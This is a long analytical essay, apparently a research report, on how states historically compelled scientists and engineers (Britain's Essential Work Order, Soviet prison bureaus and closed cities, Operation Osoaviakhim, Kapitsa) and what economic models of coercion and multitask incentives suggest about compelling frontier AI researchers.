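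Under the Essential Work Order of 1941, workers at any workplace the ministry listed as essential needed an official's permission to quit, and managers needed permission to dismiss anyone except for serious misconduct. In return, workers got a guaranteed weekly wage and decent welfare arrangements. Parker judged the order perhaps the most effective and least resented compulsion of civilian workers in the war. AI researchers who could not resign might likewise accept the rule more readily if their company could not fire them for raising a safety problem.

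Young scientists had the least choice. Technical officers interviewed them at their universities before they graduated and provisionally assigned them to the armed forces, a government department or industry. Freeman Dyson, later a famous physicist, left Cambridge in 1943, and the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow assigned him to analyse bombing operations. Dyson told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, "I would go wherever I was sent", but said Snow still told him a great many lies to make the job sound beautiful.

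The government also paid to train more scientists. From 1941 it offered state bursaries in subjects such as radio and engineering, covering university fees and living costs. Some of the best candidates turned them down because without a bursary they could still defer military service, stay longer at university and choose from more subjects. The government responded by making all technical students in England finish within two years and three months, whether or not they had a bursary.

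### Why did Congress reject national service?

President Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944 and again a year later. His supporters argued that it was unfair to send some men to fight for a soldier's pay while others could change jobs for higher wages or go on strike. Military leaders also warned that labour shortages were delaying weapons.

The first request failed. The second came after the German offensive in the Ardennes had shaken hopes of a quick victory. On 1 February 1945 the House of Representatives passed a "work or fight" bill covering men aged 18 to 45. The Senate preferred a weaker version that put more of the burden on employers, and on 3 April it rejected a compromise between the two versions by 46 votes to 29.

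Unions and business groups had both opposed the idea. The unions called it forced labour for private profit, and employers did not want the government choosing their workers. Higher wages, draft deferments and limits on changing jobs had already moved millions of people into war work, so opponents could argue that the remaining shortages were local. By April the Allied armies had crossed the Rhine, and the case for new powers was much weaker.

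Britain had fewer workers to spare than the United States and was under direct attack. Bevin, the former union leader in charge of labour, also consulted unions and employers before imposing new rules. The American bill offered workers much less in return for their freedom. A future government trying to direct AI researchers would have a better chance with Bevin's approach, but it would still need an emergency that lasted long enough for the law to pass.

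### What is different about frontier AI?

In 1940 many of the best American physicists worked at universities, which had no product competing with the government's. When a professor went to work on radar, the university lost a teacher for a few years. A frontier AI company that lends its best researchers to the state may lose its lead over competitors. The industrial firms made a similar complaint about the patent clause of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), but an AI company could lose more because its researchers build the product it depends on.

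The government also has less influence over AI than it had over wartime physics. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) argues that Bush's post-war model for relations between government, universities and industry is "pretty much broken today". Public money supported early work on methods such as reinforcement learning, but companies took over the ideas and scientists lost their say in how they were used. A new OSRD would have to bargain mainly with a few companies that own the models and have many other customers.

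AI researchers' pay would make the bargain expensive. Los Alamos could roughly match a professor's salary, but some AI researchers have received packages worth tens of millions of dollars. At an average of $10 million a year, the entire wartime research spending of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), in 2020 dollars, would pay about 800 researchers for one year, with nothing left for chips. A government could pay them much less if they believed in the work or had no choice. But a drafted researcher on a soldier's salary, working beside a colleague with millions in shares, would have a bigger grievance than the soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment (SED) did.

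The Manhattan Project's workforce was international, as the workforce of frontier AI companies is today. The project relied heavily on refugees from Europe and on a British team. Enrico Fermi, who led the first nuclear reactor experiment, was legally an enemy alien until October 1942. Many of the refugees had fled the governments they were working against. Frontier AI companies in the United States employ many researchers from China, the country most likely to be its rival in an AI race. Some may have family there, and others may not see it as an enemy. A government that compelled these researchers to stay would worry about their loyalty.

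A shared enemy may matter most of all. Most leading American physicists had joined OSRD's work before Pearl Harbor because they feared what Germany might do. AI researchers today disagree about whether the greatest danger is China, their own government or the technology itself. An invasion could quickly unite many of them, as the fall of France united Bush's group, but a contract dispute over surveillance or autonomous weapons is more likely to divide them.

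Even at Los Alamos, a scientist's reason for joining could disappear before the work was done. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, joined because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building one, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

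## How did the Soviet Union make scientists and engineers work?

The Soviet state compelled technical experts in four ways. From 1940, the law forbade ordinary employees to quit and let ministries move engineers between workplaces. Arrested specialists worked in prison laboratories and design bureaus called sharashkas. After World War II, the army deported German engineers to the Soviet Union. The state built closed cities, secret towns where free scientists lived well but could not come and go as they liked.

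### The decrees of 1940

On 26 June 1940, a year before Germany invaded, a decree lengthened the working day and tied people to their jobs. It forbade "voluntary withdrawal" from a job or voluntary transfer to another (translated in *Hours Lengthened and Freedom to Change Work Lost*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). Only a director could release a worker, and only for a few reasons, such as illness or a place at a college. Anyone who left without permission risked two to four months in prison. Absence also became a crime, and arriving more than 20 minutes late already counted as absence.

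A second decree, in October, let ministries move engineers, designers, technicians, foremen, accountants and the more skilled workers between enterprises "independently of the territorial location". Wright (1940), a Trotskyist critic of Stalin, quoted the text. The state paid to move the family and its furniture, gave the worker a bonus and full pay for the journey, and released the wife from her own job, according to the Evening Post's *Labour in Russia* (1940). An engineer who refused to go was treated as having quit and faced the same penalties.

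On paper, the June decree was not much harsher than Britain's Defence Regulation 58A of the same year. But the British ministry seldom had to give a scientist an order, while Soviet courts convicted millions of people under the decree. In December 1941 the penalty for leaving a war factory rose to between five and eight years' imprisonment. In the Kuibyshev region on the Volga, the prosecutions reduced turnover, although the accompanying propaganda campaign and show trials failed.

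These laws kept people in their jobs but did not specify what they should invent. They covered so many workers that nobody can say which weapons depended on the laws. The criminal penalties for quitting lasted until 1956. New graduates also had to work for their first few years wherever the state assigned them, which later helped the secret laboratories recruit.

### Did the police arrest people for their skills?

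*From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) summarises the findings of the historian Asif Siddiqi, who has done the most thorough research on the sharashkas. These prison bureaus came in three waves, in the early 1930s, during the Great Terror later that decade, and in the late 1940s, each coinciding with a purge of educated people.

In the first wave, imprisoned aircraft designers in Moscow produced the I-5 fighter, which flew in April 1930. The secret police quarrelled with industrial managers over the use of prisoners, and temporarily closed the prison design bureaus after repression eased in 1931.

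The Soviet secret police probably more often arrested people for political reasons and later realised that they were holding engineers than arrested them for their skills. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* instead describes a simple plan, in which the state accused engineers trained before the revolution of sabotage and then made them work. Siddiqi found some support for this view, because the police sometimes targeted useful professions and "recruited" geologists for mining operations by arresting them. But recruitment does not explain the Great Terror well. The police arrested more than 100 physicists in Leningrad alone in 1937 and 1938, according to the New Statesman. In January 1938 they shot Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, who had led the country's main rocket institute, which a state trying to collect rocket engineers would be unlikely to do.

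### Life in a sharashka

The police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, in October 1937 and accused him of sabotage and spying. They later had him list the specialists he needed for a prison design bureau. Leonid Kerber, an engineer imprisoned there, wrote in a memoir that Tupolev tried to name only people already under arrest, because he feared that the police would arrest anyone else he listed.

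Kerber writes that the prisoners slept in dormitories inside the design building in Moscow, ate better than many free citizens and exercised in a cage on the roof. Free engineers and draughtsmen worked beside them and went home in the evening. Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2 bomber, which first flew in January 1941. Another team in the same prison, under Vladimir Petlyakov, did the early work on the Pe-2, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000. The state freed Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in July 1941, a month after the German invasion.

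Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, was arrested in June 1938. The police beat him, and a court sentenced him to ten years. He spent months at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he developed scurvy and lost teeth. In 1940 he joined Tupolev's prison bureau, and in 1942 he moved to another in Kazan that was developing rocket boosters for aircraft. The engineers there saw a successful design as a way to get released. Korolev was released in July 1944.

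Korolev was a free man when he led the team that launched Sputnik, 13 years after his release, though people often cite him to argue that the sharashkas worked. The two bombers are better evidence because prisoners designed them, but most of those prisoners had designed aircraft just as successfully before their arrest.

At Marfino, a prison laboratory on the edge of Moscow, prisoners and free engineers had to develop a telephone that nobody could tap. The prisoners included the writers Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, a mathematics teacher by training, and Lev Kopelev, a linguist. Kopelev studied how to recognise speech from printed patterns of sound. By his own account, he also willingly helped the police to identify a man who had telephoned the US embassy to warn it about a Soviet spy, because he thought the caller was a traitor. The free engineers later said the laboratory had produced a working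 scrambler in the early 1950s.

A prisoner who refused to work, or whom the managers no longer wanted, could expect to go back to an ordinary camp. Prisoners understood this without guards having to mention it. Solzhenitsyn left Marfino for a camp in Kazakhstan in 1950, after losing interest in the work.

Kerber's memoir, Kopelev's memoirs and Solzhenitsyn's novel *In the First Circle* have shaped most accounts of daily life in the sharashkas. All three men survived, and all describe bureaus in or near Moscow. Wikipedia cites an order of November 1949 that extended the system from military work to civilian research, particularly in remote parts of the country. Much less is known about these civilian bureaus, which lasted only until 1953. Siddiqi (2014) complains in *Stalin's scientists* that Western readers still see Soviet science as "a simplistic dichotomy of good versus evil". Kopelev,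 who helped his jailers out of conviction, doesn't fit that dichotomy.

### The Germans taken in October 1946

Many German engineers in the Soviet occupation zone were already working for the Soviet Union by choice, since it offered food and a job. The physicist Heinz Barwich, who was unemployed with three small children and a fourth on the way, said he did not find the decision to go difficult, according to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators*. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* reports that the Soviet atomic programme had taken on well over a hundred German technicians by the end of 1945.

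Most of the others wanted to stay in Germany. On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a secret decision to move the missile work and its German experts to the Soviet Union (Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*). Ivan Serov, a deputy of the security chief Lavrenty Beria, had managers in Germany list their most useful people. The managers had to keep quiet so that nobody would flee to the West, according to Aviation of World War II. The resulting list had 2,200 names, 1,250 of them for aircraft work (RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*).

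On the night of 21 October, soldiers put about 2,300 specialists, along with their families, on trains. Serov had 2,500 counterintelligence officers for the job. Historians call it Operation Osoaviakhim, and RussianSpaceWeb says that was the Soviet code name. But Wikipedia's *Operation Osoaviakhim* reports that nobody has found the name in Soviet archives, and traces it to a news agency run by the American occupation authorities.

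Most of the Germans spent their Soviet years without an employment contract. Those who already had agreements with Soviet employers in Germany thought the deportation had broken those agreements. A protest letter written a week later called the deportation an insult even to people who had been prepared to move. To get everyone at once, the state had turned some willing employees into captives overnight.

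About 3,000 Germans worked in the Soviet Union under these programmes. Only a minority had university degrees. The rocket team, led by Helmut Gröttrup, ended up on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. It designed several missiles, which Soviet engineers studied but never built. Mick reports that the Germans had little say over goals or resources unless a powerful Soviet official took their side. They also had no patriotic reason to try hard, and the authorities kept them isolated from Soviet life. Other groups achieved more. Nikolaus Riehl's group helped produce uranium metal for the bomb project, and engine designers at Kuibyshev contributed to the turboprop that powers the Tu-95 bomber.

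A German who wanted to stop working had little to bargain with, because the state decided when anyone went home. In June 1948 the engine designer Manfred Gerlach wrote to the interior minister that he had always seen his work as reparation for German war guilt. Mick doubts such statements, which often came with a request to leave. The memoirs need the same caution. Manfred von Ardenne, who worked on the atomic project, wrote that he had come to see a Soviet bomb as a way to keep the peace, but East German officials had a letter in which he had offered his services to the Americans.

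Most of the deportees were well treated and worked for four to eight years, but many did not return until 1958, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*. Before releasing people with sensitive knowledge, the authorities moved them to unclassified work, sometimes for years, so that what they knew would go out of date.

### Kapitsa and the bomb

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked under Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge since 1921 and spent most summers in the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1934, at the end of one visit, officials told him that he could not return to Cambridge. Agents followed him openly. Fradkin (2025) published the reports on him that the Leningrad secret police sent to local party leaders, in *Возвращение П.Л. Капицы в СССР*.

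The exit ban kept Kapitsa in the Soviet Union, but he could not do physics there because he had no laboratory, and he thought of switching to physiology. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) describes how the state had to build him an institute in Moscow and buy his equipment from Cambridge. He went two years without research. The ban also worked against the state abroad, because it confirmed the fears of Soviet scientists who had not come home. One of them, the physicist George Gamow, had advised Kapitsa not to make the trip.

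Kapitsa then invented a cheaper way to make liquid oxygen, and by 1943 he was running a government department to produce it. In 1945 he joined the committee in charge of the atomic bomb, which Beria led, and the two soon fell out. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin on 3 October and again on 25 November, asking to leave. He complained that Beria held the conductor's baton but could not read the score. Stalin released him from the project in December.

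Kapitsa became known in the West as the man who refused to build the bomb, which The New York Review of Books lists as one of several legends. Kozhevnikov thinks he wanted to run the project himself. The letters support this reading, and Kapitsa raises no moral objection to the weapon in either of them. In November he proposed a two-year plan for building the plants and a cheaper route to the bomb, and complained that he felt responsible for everything "and yet I have no power to do things my way". His son told PBS that Kapitsa and Beria "were rivals, you see".

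The government punished Kapitsa later, for a different stated reason. In his notes of a January 1946 meeting with Stalin, Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific director, recorded doubts about whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working "for the benefit of the Motherland or not". That August, the government dismissed Kapitsa from the oxygen department and from his own institute, saying his machines were inferior to German ones. Kozhevnikov found no document that proves Beria arranged the dismissal, but thinks it likely.

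Kapitsa moved to his country house and did small experiments there. He kept a university chair until January 1950, and seems to have lost it for staying away from the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. After Beria's arrest in 1953 he asked for his old position, and he was director of his institute again in 1955. He lost nearly nine years at the institute for refusing, but he kept his freedom. He was world famous and Stalin read his letters, so an ordinary physicist could not have counted on the same treatment.

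### Arzamas-16

Yuli Khariton, who had trained in Cambridge under Kapitsa's sponsorship, was the bomb's chief designer at a laboratory in a former monastery town east of Moscow. The laboratory opened in April 1946. It was first called Arzamas-60, after a city 60 kilometres away, but officials changed the name to Arzamas-16 when they realised that the number gave away the location. By 1948 the town was completely cut off. Scientists had to write their reports by hand because the authorities did not trust typists, according to the Nuclear Museum. The laboratory tested its first bomb in August 1949.

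Residents of closed towns who wanted to travel had to justify the trip, state their route, sign a secrecy pledge and learn a cover story. *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*, published by the state-backed outlet Gateway to Russia, reports that these rules loosened in 1954. From 1957 people could get a long-term pass, which at first allowed one trip a week, and could lose it for three months if they came back late.

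Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the closed cities took their isolation and their misleading names from the prison camps. The camps also supplied the builders. According to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, many were Soviet citizens whom the state treated as criminals because they had survived German captivity.

The scientists on the bomb project had privileges that most Soviet citizens lacked. At a meeting in January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov that even a poor country could let a few thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. The government raised scientists' pay steeply that spring. Closed cities had well-stocked shops and little crime at a time when much of the country was hungry. After the 1949 test, the leading designers received cars, houses and the country's highest honours. According to a well-known but undocumented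 story, Beria gave the highest awards to those he would have shot if the bomb had failed. People on the project evidently found the story believable.

Scientists could not always refuse an assignment. Andrei Sakharov turned down two invitations to work on nuclear weapons, but in 1948 the government put him, without asking him, in a group studying the hydrogen bomb, and in 1950 it sent him to Arzamas-16. He later wrote that he worked hard there because he believed the country needed the weapon.

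### Why did the prisons give way to closed cities?

No known document records a decision to replace sharashkas (prison laboratories) with closed cities. The state expanded both for several years and closed the sharashkas only after Stalin died and Beria fell from power. It probably shifted to closed cities because of what it needed after 1945.

A sharashka suited a limited task, such as designing one bomber or one telephone, but an atomic programme needed thousands of people for decades, including new graduates who had never been arrested. Early release was also a reward the state could give only once, and it left a free person who knew state secrets. In a closed city the state could keep rewarding people, and their families and schools gave them further reasons to stay. Many senior engineers were former prisoners who already knew how to work under guard. David-Fox reports Siddiqi's finding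 that they brought the sharashka's secrecy, strict hierarchy and rigid reporting into the later weapons industry.

This explanation is partly guesswork. The Russian Academy of Sciences published ten volumes of documents on the atomic project between 1998 and 2009, but officials chose what to declassify, and decrees rarely record why a physicist stayed. The 1990s offer a rough test of it, because the closed cities stayed fenced after the money ran out. The Moscow Times' *Security Falters in Decaying Atomic City* reported that scientists at Arzamas-16 were waiting weeks for their pay. One man with a physics doctorate had left after 12 years to run a small brewery, and said that many young people had gone too. The privileges had evidently done a great deal to keep scientists there.

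### What could a state copy for AI?

Isolation would be the easiest part of the Soviet system to copy. A government could move a few hundred AI researchers to a guarded site with its own data centre for far less than Stalin spent on plutonium cities. It could also keep researchers away from current work for a time, as the Soviet Union did with the Germans. If the computing power a model needs keeps halving every eight months as methods improve, then after two years, or three halvings, a quarantined researcher's methods would need eight times as much computing power as the new ones.

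A state can enforce exit restrictions with only a border and a list of names, and China already uses them on AI founders. Kapitsa's two idle years suggest that keeping a researcher at home isn't enough, because the state must also supply the laboratory, which for AI means chips. A rule against quitting doesn't require terror either, since Britain had one during the war.

The Soviet system of privileges would be hard to copy today. A warm flat and access to a well-stocked shop meant a lot in 1948, when no other employer could offer them and nobody could emigrate. Such privileges would not persuade an AI researcher with shares worth millions, though access to more computing power than any company has might.

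The sharashka's bargain of release in return for work depended on terror. The state had to imprison scientists before it could offer them release, and a prison design bureau was attractive only compared with forced labor in a gold mine. Russia today still arrests scientists but does not put them to work in prison laboratories. Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky* reports that at least 12 scientists linked to hypersonic weapons research have been arrested for treason since 2018, and that several died in custody. Re: Russia's *Velvet Terror* counts no more than 30 scholars in prison and calls the repression piecemeal. Repression on this scale may be enough to frighten scientists into silence, but it does not make them design missiles.

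Even in the closed cities and the well-paid institutes around them, scientists worked partly out of fear, because they remembered the arrests of 1938. Lev Landau, one of the country's best theoretical physicists, was arrested that year and spent a year in prison before the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa got him released. He later did calculations for the bomb in Moscow and won state prizes for them, but privately called himself a learned slave. When Stalin died, Landau told a colleague that he was no longer afraid, and he stopped working on the bomb.

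## Do compelled experts do good work?

Compelled experts usually work hard, and some have done excellent work. Problems arise mostly in work that nobody else can inspect. A threat can make an engineer work harder while lowering the quality of the work, including in places that no test covers, and making the engineer less candid with superiors about its flaws.

### How threats buy effort

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can buy the means to threaten workers. The paper calls these means "guns", a term that also covers guards, friendly courts and the confiscation of identity documents. A worker who rejects the job suffers harm g from the employer and then escapes to the best alternative, worth ū, so refusing is worth ū − g. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely. The employer can pay for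 success and punish failure.

In this model, a threat lets the employer pay less for a success. Suppose it cuts that payment by $100. The employer then saves $80 on average with a worker who succeeds 80% of the time, but only $20 with one who succeeds 20% of the time. Employers who want hard work therefore gain more from threats, and employers who can threaten workers more easily demand harder work. Coercion always raises effort in the model, but it also always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, because it hurts the worker more than the extra effort helps the employer.

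When workers have good alternatives (a high ū), the employer has to offer more for each success, so it settles for less effort and gains less from threats. AI researchers can join a rival company, move abroad, start a firm or live on their savings, so they are unpromising targets for coercion.

A government has two ways around this. In a crisis, it may value a better AI model so highly that it uses coercion anyway. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's economic model, more valuable output also leads to more coercion. The government can also make the workers' alternatives worse. The economic model includes the chance that a worker who escapes ends up with another coercive employer. If that chance is one half, the alternative loses value equal to the average threat in the economy. If it is nine in ten, the loss is nine times as large, because most people who escape will have to escape again. Researchers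 have plenty of other jobs to go to if the government compels a single AI company, but few if it compels the whole industry and imposes an exit ban.

The model fits state compulsion of AI researchers badly in two ways. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think it applies most directly to private employers, and it assumes that workers have no money. If workers could pay large enough penalties for failure, their outside options would no longer affect how much coercion the employer used. Many AI researchers own valuable shares, which a state could threaten to confiscate, so their good outside options may protect them less than the basic model suggests.

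Coercion also affects who stays. Blattman (2010), in *The economics of child soldiering*, summarised a theory of why some armed groups coerce their recruits. In this theory, able people know they have good alternatives and run away if coerced. Rebel armies are very different from AI companies, but if an order left researchers some way to leave, the best would probably also go first.

Workers who stay have less reason to become good at their current job. In an extension of the model, employers coerce workers more when those workers are more productive in that job, and less when they have better prospects elsewhere. Workers therefore neglect skills that only their current employer can use, and even have a reason to sabotage its equipment. An engineer in this position would study general methods and avoid becoming the only person who understands the company's training system.

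Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as one explanation for why slavery was common in work that needed effort and rarer in work that needed care, a pattern the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea described. Some galleys, for instance, used free crews because a better arrangement of the oars required skilled rowers. Fenoaltea's own explanation was that punishment is a poor way to make people careful.

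### Visible work and unseen checking

An AI researcher's manager can see a benchmark score or a missed deadline, but will find it much harder to tell whether the researcher reran a surprising result or checked the data for mistakes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. When tasks compete for the same attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may work harder on what the tests cover and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In such jobs, a flat wage can be the best contract even if the employer can measure one task well, because people enjoy working up to a point and will do some of each task without a bonus.

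The following illustration uses invented numbers. A researcher divides effort between visible work, t1, and unseen checking, t2, to get the most from:

b × t1 + 2m√t2 − (t1 + t2)² / 2

Here b is the reward for visible work or the penalty for not doing it, and m is the researcher's personal commitment to getting things right. The last term is the strain of working, which grows faster as total effort increases.

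One more unit of visible work brings the researcher b and adds t1 + t2 in strain, so the researcher stops when total effort, t1 + t2, equals b. One more unit of checking brings m/√t2 and adds the same strain, so m/√t2 must also equal b. Effort on checking is therefore t2 = (m/b)².

| Situation | b | m | Visible work (t1) | Checking (t2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 4 | 6 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
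| Heavier penalty | 5 | 6 | 3.56 | 1.44 |
| Heavier penalty, weaker commitment | 5 | 4 | 4.36 | 0.64 |

Between the top row and the bottom one, total effort rises by a quarter, visible work grows to about two and a half times its old level, and checking falls by 72%. An official who saw only the visible work would conclude that the threat had succeeded.

A crisis can also strengthen commitment. With the heavier penalty, m would have to rise from 6 to 7.5 for checking to stay at 2.25. A shared enemy might raise it that much, but an order to drop a safeguard that researchers had chosen to build would more likely weaken their commitment.

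The illustration treats m as fixed, so it can't explain why a threat would change someone's commitment. It leaves out colleagues who catch mistakes, later tests, and the option to resign. It also assumes that each hour of checking takes an hour away from visible work, although a researcher who finds a bug early may save a week of training. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task makes more sense when work on one task makes the other easier in this way. The researcher in the example also gets no satisfaction from visible work, so with m at 6 and b below about 3.3 they would only check, which is hardly realistic.

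Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also suggests that a sensible government could pay researchers a flat salary and give the checking to people who had no delivery date to meet. They recommend splitting jobs in this way, with the easily measured tasks in one and the rest in another. The checkers would still need the researchers to tell them where the weak spots were. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict outside activities most when the work is hard to measure, which is an argument for an isolated site.

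A penalty on results can also tempt people to fake the results. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her performance rating. An AI researcher under threat could similarly let test questions into a model's training data. The model's score would go up, and officials might not discover the cheating until they used the model for something new.

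### What did forced silence do to invention?

Both models are theories. The largest body of evidence on the sixth demand, at least on orders to keep silent, comes from American patent secrecy in the Second World War. The patent office ordered that about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25, be kept secret, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and inventors could not appeal. On 30 November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

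In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this to measure the effects of secrecy. One comparison followed firms that had filed patents before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it. When a larger share of a firm's wartime applications in a field was made secret, the firm was more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated in small firms and firms without government research contracts.

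Gross also compared secret inventions from early and late in the war. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He matched each with open patents of the same type and year, and counted how often later patents cited them. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. The gap appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years later, then faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently stopping others from building on the ideas.

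Du Pont's product catalogues suggest that secrecy also kept goods off the market. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in them, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

The secrecy orders did achieve their purpose. New technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, as the orders ended. Gross also found no detectable loss of citations for firms that did research for the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Secrecy may have hurt these firms less because they had a government customer and could ask permission to show an invention to suppliers.

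This evidence is limited because nobody forced these inventors to work, and because the patent records can't fully separate firms that stopped inventing from firms that stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it more likely that firms stopped inventing, because the effect was concentrated in small firms, and large ones would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. The results suggest that a secret government AI project could keep its own researchers productive if it let them talk to each other, and that most of the damage would fall on companies outside the project, which could no longer build on its work.

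### What a state loses when experts leave

In April 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) follows 26 chemists who lost their posts in Germany or Austria and later worked in the United States. It compares 60 technical fields in which at least one of these émigrés had a US patent with 106 in which only other German and Austrian academic chemists did.

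After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in the others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow, so the researchers also made an estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which gave a rise of 71%. The estimates fell most when the researchers allowed for trends that already existed in each field, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

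Only 13 of the 26 émigrés held any US patents, and together they held 157 over 50 years. Most of the gain came from Americans who were new to these fields, many of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Moser and colleagues found little sign that Americans already in the fields became more productive. A country that gains a leading AI researcher may likewise gain the students and colleagues who follow that person into a subject.

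Germany dismissed its chemists and did not try to make them work, so the study does not show how they would have performed under guard. A government could still take it as an argument for exit restrictions, which at least keep such people away from a rival. But exit restrictions don't attract new people, and foreign researchers who see a country compelling their colleagues may go elsewhere.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how the dismissals of scientists and Allied bombing affected German research. Losing 10% of scientists cut research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and the decline persisted. Losing star scientists did much more damage. Losing 10% of facilities cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and output recovered. Equipment may matter more now, and AI research depends heavily on specialised chips. *What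 Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute, 2021) found that when scientists lose specialised equipment in fires, floods or explosions, their output falls substantially and lastingly.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) conclude that tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill, is crucial to designing a nuclear bomb. They define explicit knowledge, by contrast, as what people can put into "words or symbols" and therefore copy (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Drawing on designers' recollections and the history of how the weapons spread, they also conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of this skill, even with the old documents.

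The argument is historical and doesn't measure how much of the skill is tacit. But it points to a weakness in compulsion, because officials can't easily tell whether an engineer has withheld a remark about why the last training run nearly failed.

A Cold War experiment at the Livermore laboratory in California is the best counterexample. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them for a credible design using only unclassified information. They produced one on paper. But they were willing, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they did not have to build it.

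### The bombers that flew

The bombers and rocket boosters designed in Soviet prison bureaus show that compulsion can produce good engineering. They are also evidence against the claim that frightened people can't do creative technical work.

They fit the two models fairly well. A prisoner whose alternative was a gold mine in Kolyma had a very low ū, so threats were effective. Test flights also reveal much of the designers' unseen work, because a pilot soon finds out whether the controls respond. Many of the prisoners had strong professional pride, and some wanted their country to win the war, so their m may have stayed high despite how the state had treated them.

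The bombers show that coerced teams can succeed, but not that coercion helped. Most of the designers were already successful, and nobody knows what they would have built if the police had left them alone. The prison bureaus that produced something are also the ones people remember.

A compelled AI team could probably also build a model that scored well on tests. But a model can pass every test officials have thought of and still behave badly in a situation they didn't foresee. The aircraft comparison is therefore stronger for narrow tools with a clear measure of success, such as a program that finds flaws in software, than for a general model that officials want to trust with many different tasks.

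### How many people would a state need?

As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. A government that wanted to take over a project might need far fewer people than the company employs.

Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers and engineers, of whom 150 would willingly work for the government. If a government project needs all 1,000, officials must replace or compel the other 850. If AI can do nine tenths of the work, the project needs only 100 people, and officials have no reason to draft anyone, provided the volunteers have the right skills. The other 850 could all resign in protest without stopping the project, so threatening mass resignation would give staff much less influence.

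The calculation changes if the volunteers lack a skill that AI can't supply. Losing 20 people removes 2% of the staff from a project of 1,000 but 20% from a project of 100, where those 20 may be the only ones who know how to rescue a failing training run. A government would have fewer people to watch in the smaller project, but each would be harder to replace.

A model that can write code and run experiments could do part of the work of building its successor, which also makes its weights more worth taking. It is unclear how long a project using those weights could keep going without the original team.

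For the people who remain, more of the job is deciding which of the AI's results to believe. Threats are badly suited to this work because it requires care and is hard to measure.

Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that AI doubles the visible work a researcher can produce with the same effort but does nothing for checking. The reward for each unit of effort on visible work rises from 4 to 8, and with m still at 6, checking falls from 2.25 to 0.56. If AI doubles the speed of checking as well, the amount of checking stays at 2.25, but visible output grows almost eightfold, from 1.75 to 13.75. The effect is exaggerated here because the researcher in the model also works twice as hard. Even so, each result gets much less checking than before, even without any threat. A heavier penalty for missing a deadline would reduce checking further.

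## What happened to safety in secret state laboratories?

People working under threats and deadlines tend to drop checking first. Secret nuclear and biological laboratories have a long record of accidents that show what can happen when checking fails. For each accident, it is useful to ask what people knew, whom they did not tell, what went wrong and what changed afterwards. Few of the workers involved were conscripts, so we can learn more from these accidents about secrecy than about compulsion.

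### Uranium solution at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, from ordinary uranium. If enough uranium-235 collects in one place, it reaches criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction in which splitting atoms cause others to split. In a factory this usually causes a burst of radiation rather than a bomb-like explosion, but the burst can kill anyone nearby. It takes much less uranium to reach criticality when it is dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons and slow neutrons split atoms more easily.

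Physicists at Los Alamos knew this. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed the plant would never hold that much in purified form, but it had not allowed for the water. The workers knew even less. William Wilcox, a chemist at the plant, was threatened with imprisonment if he called uranium anything but "Tuballoy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

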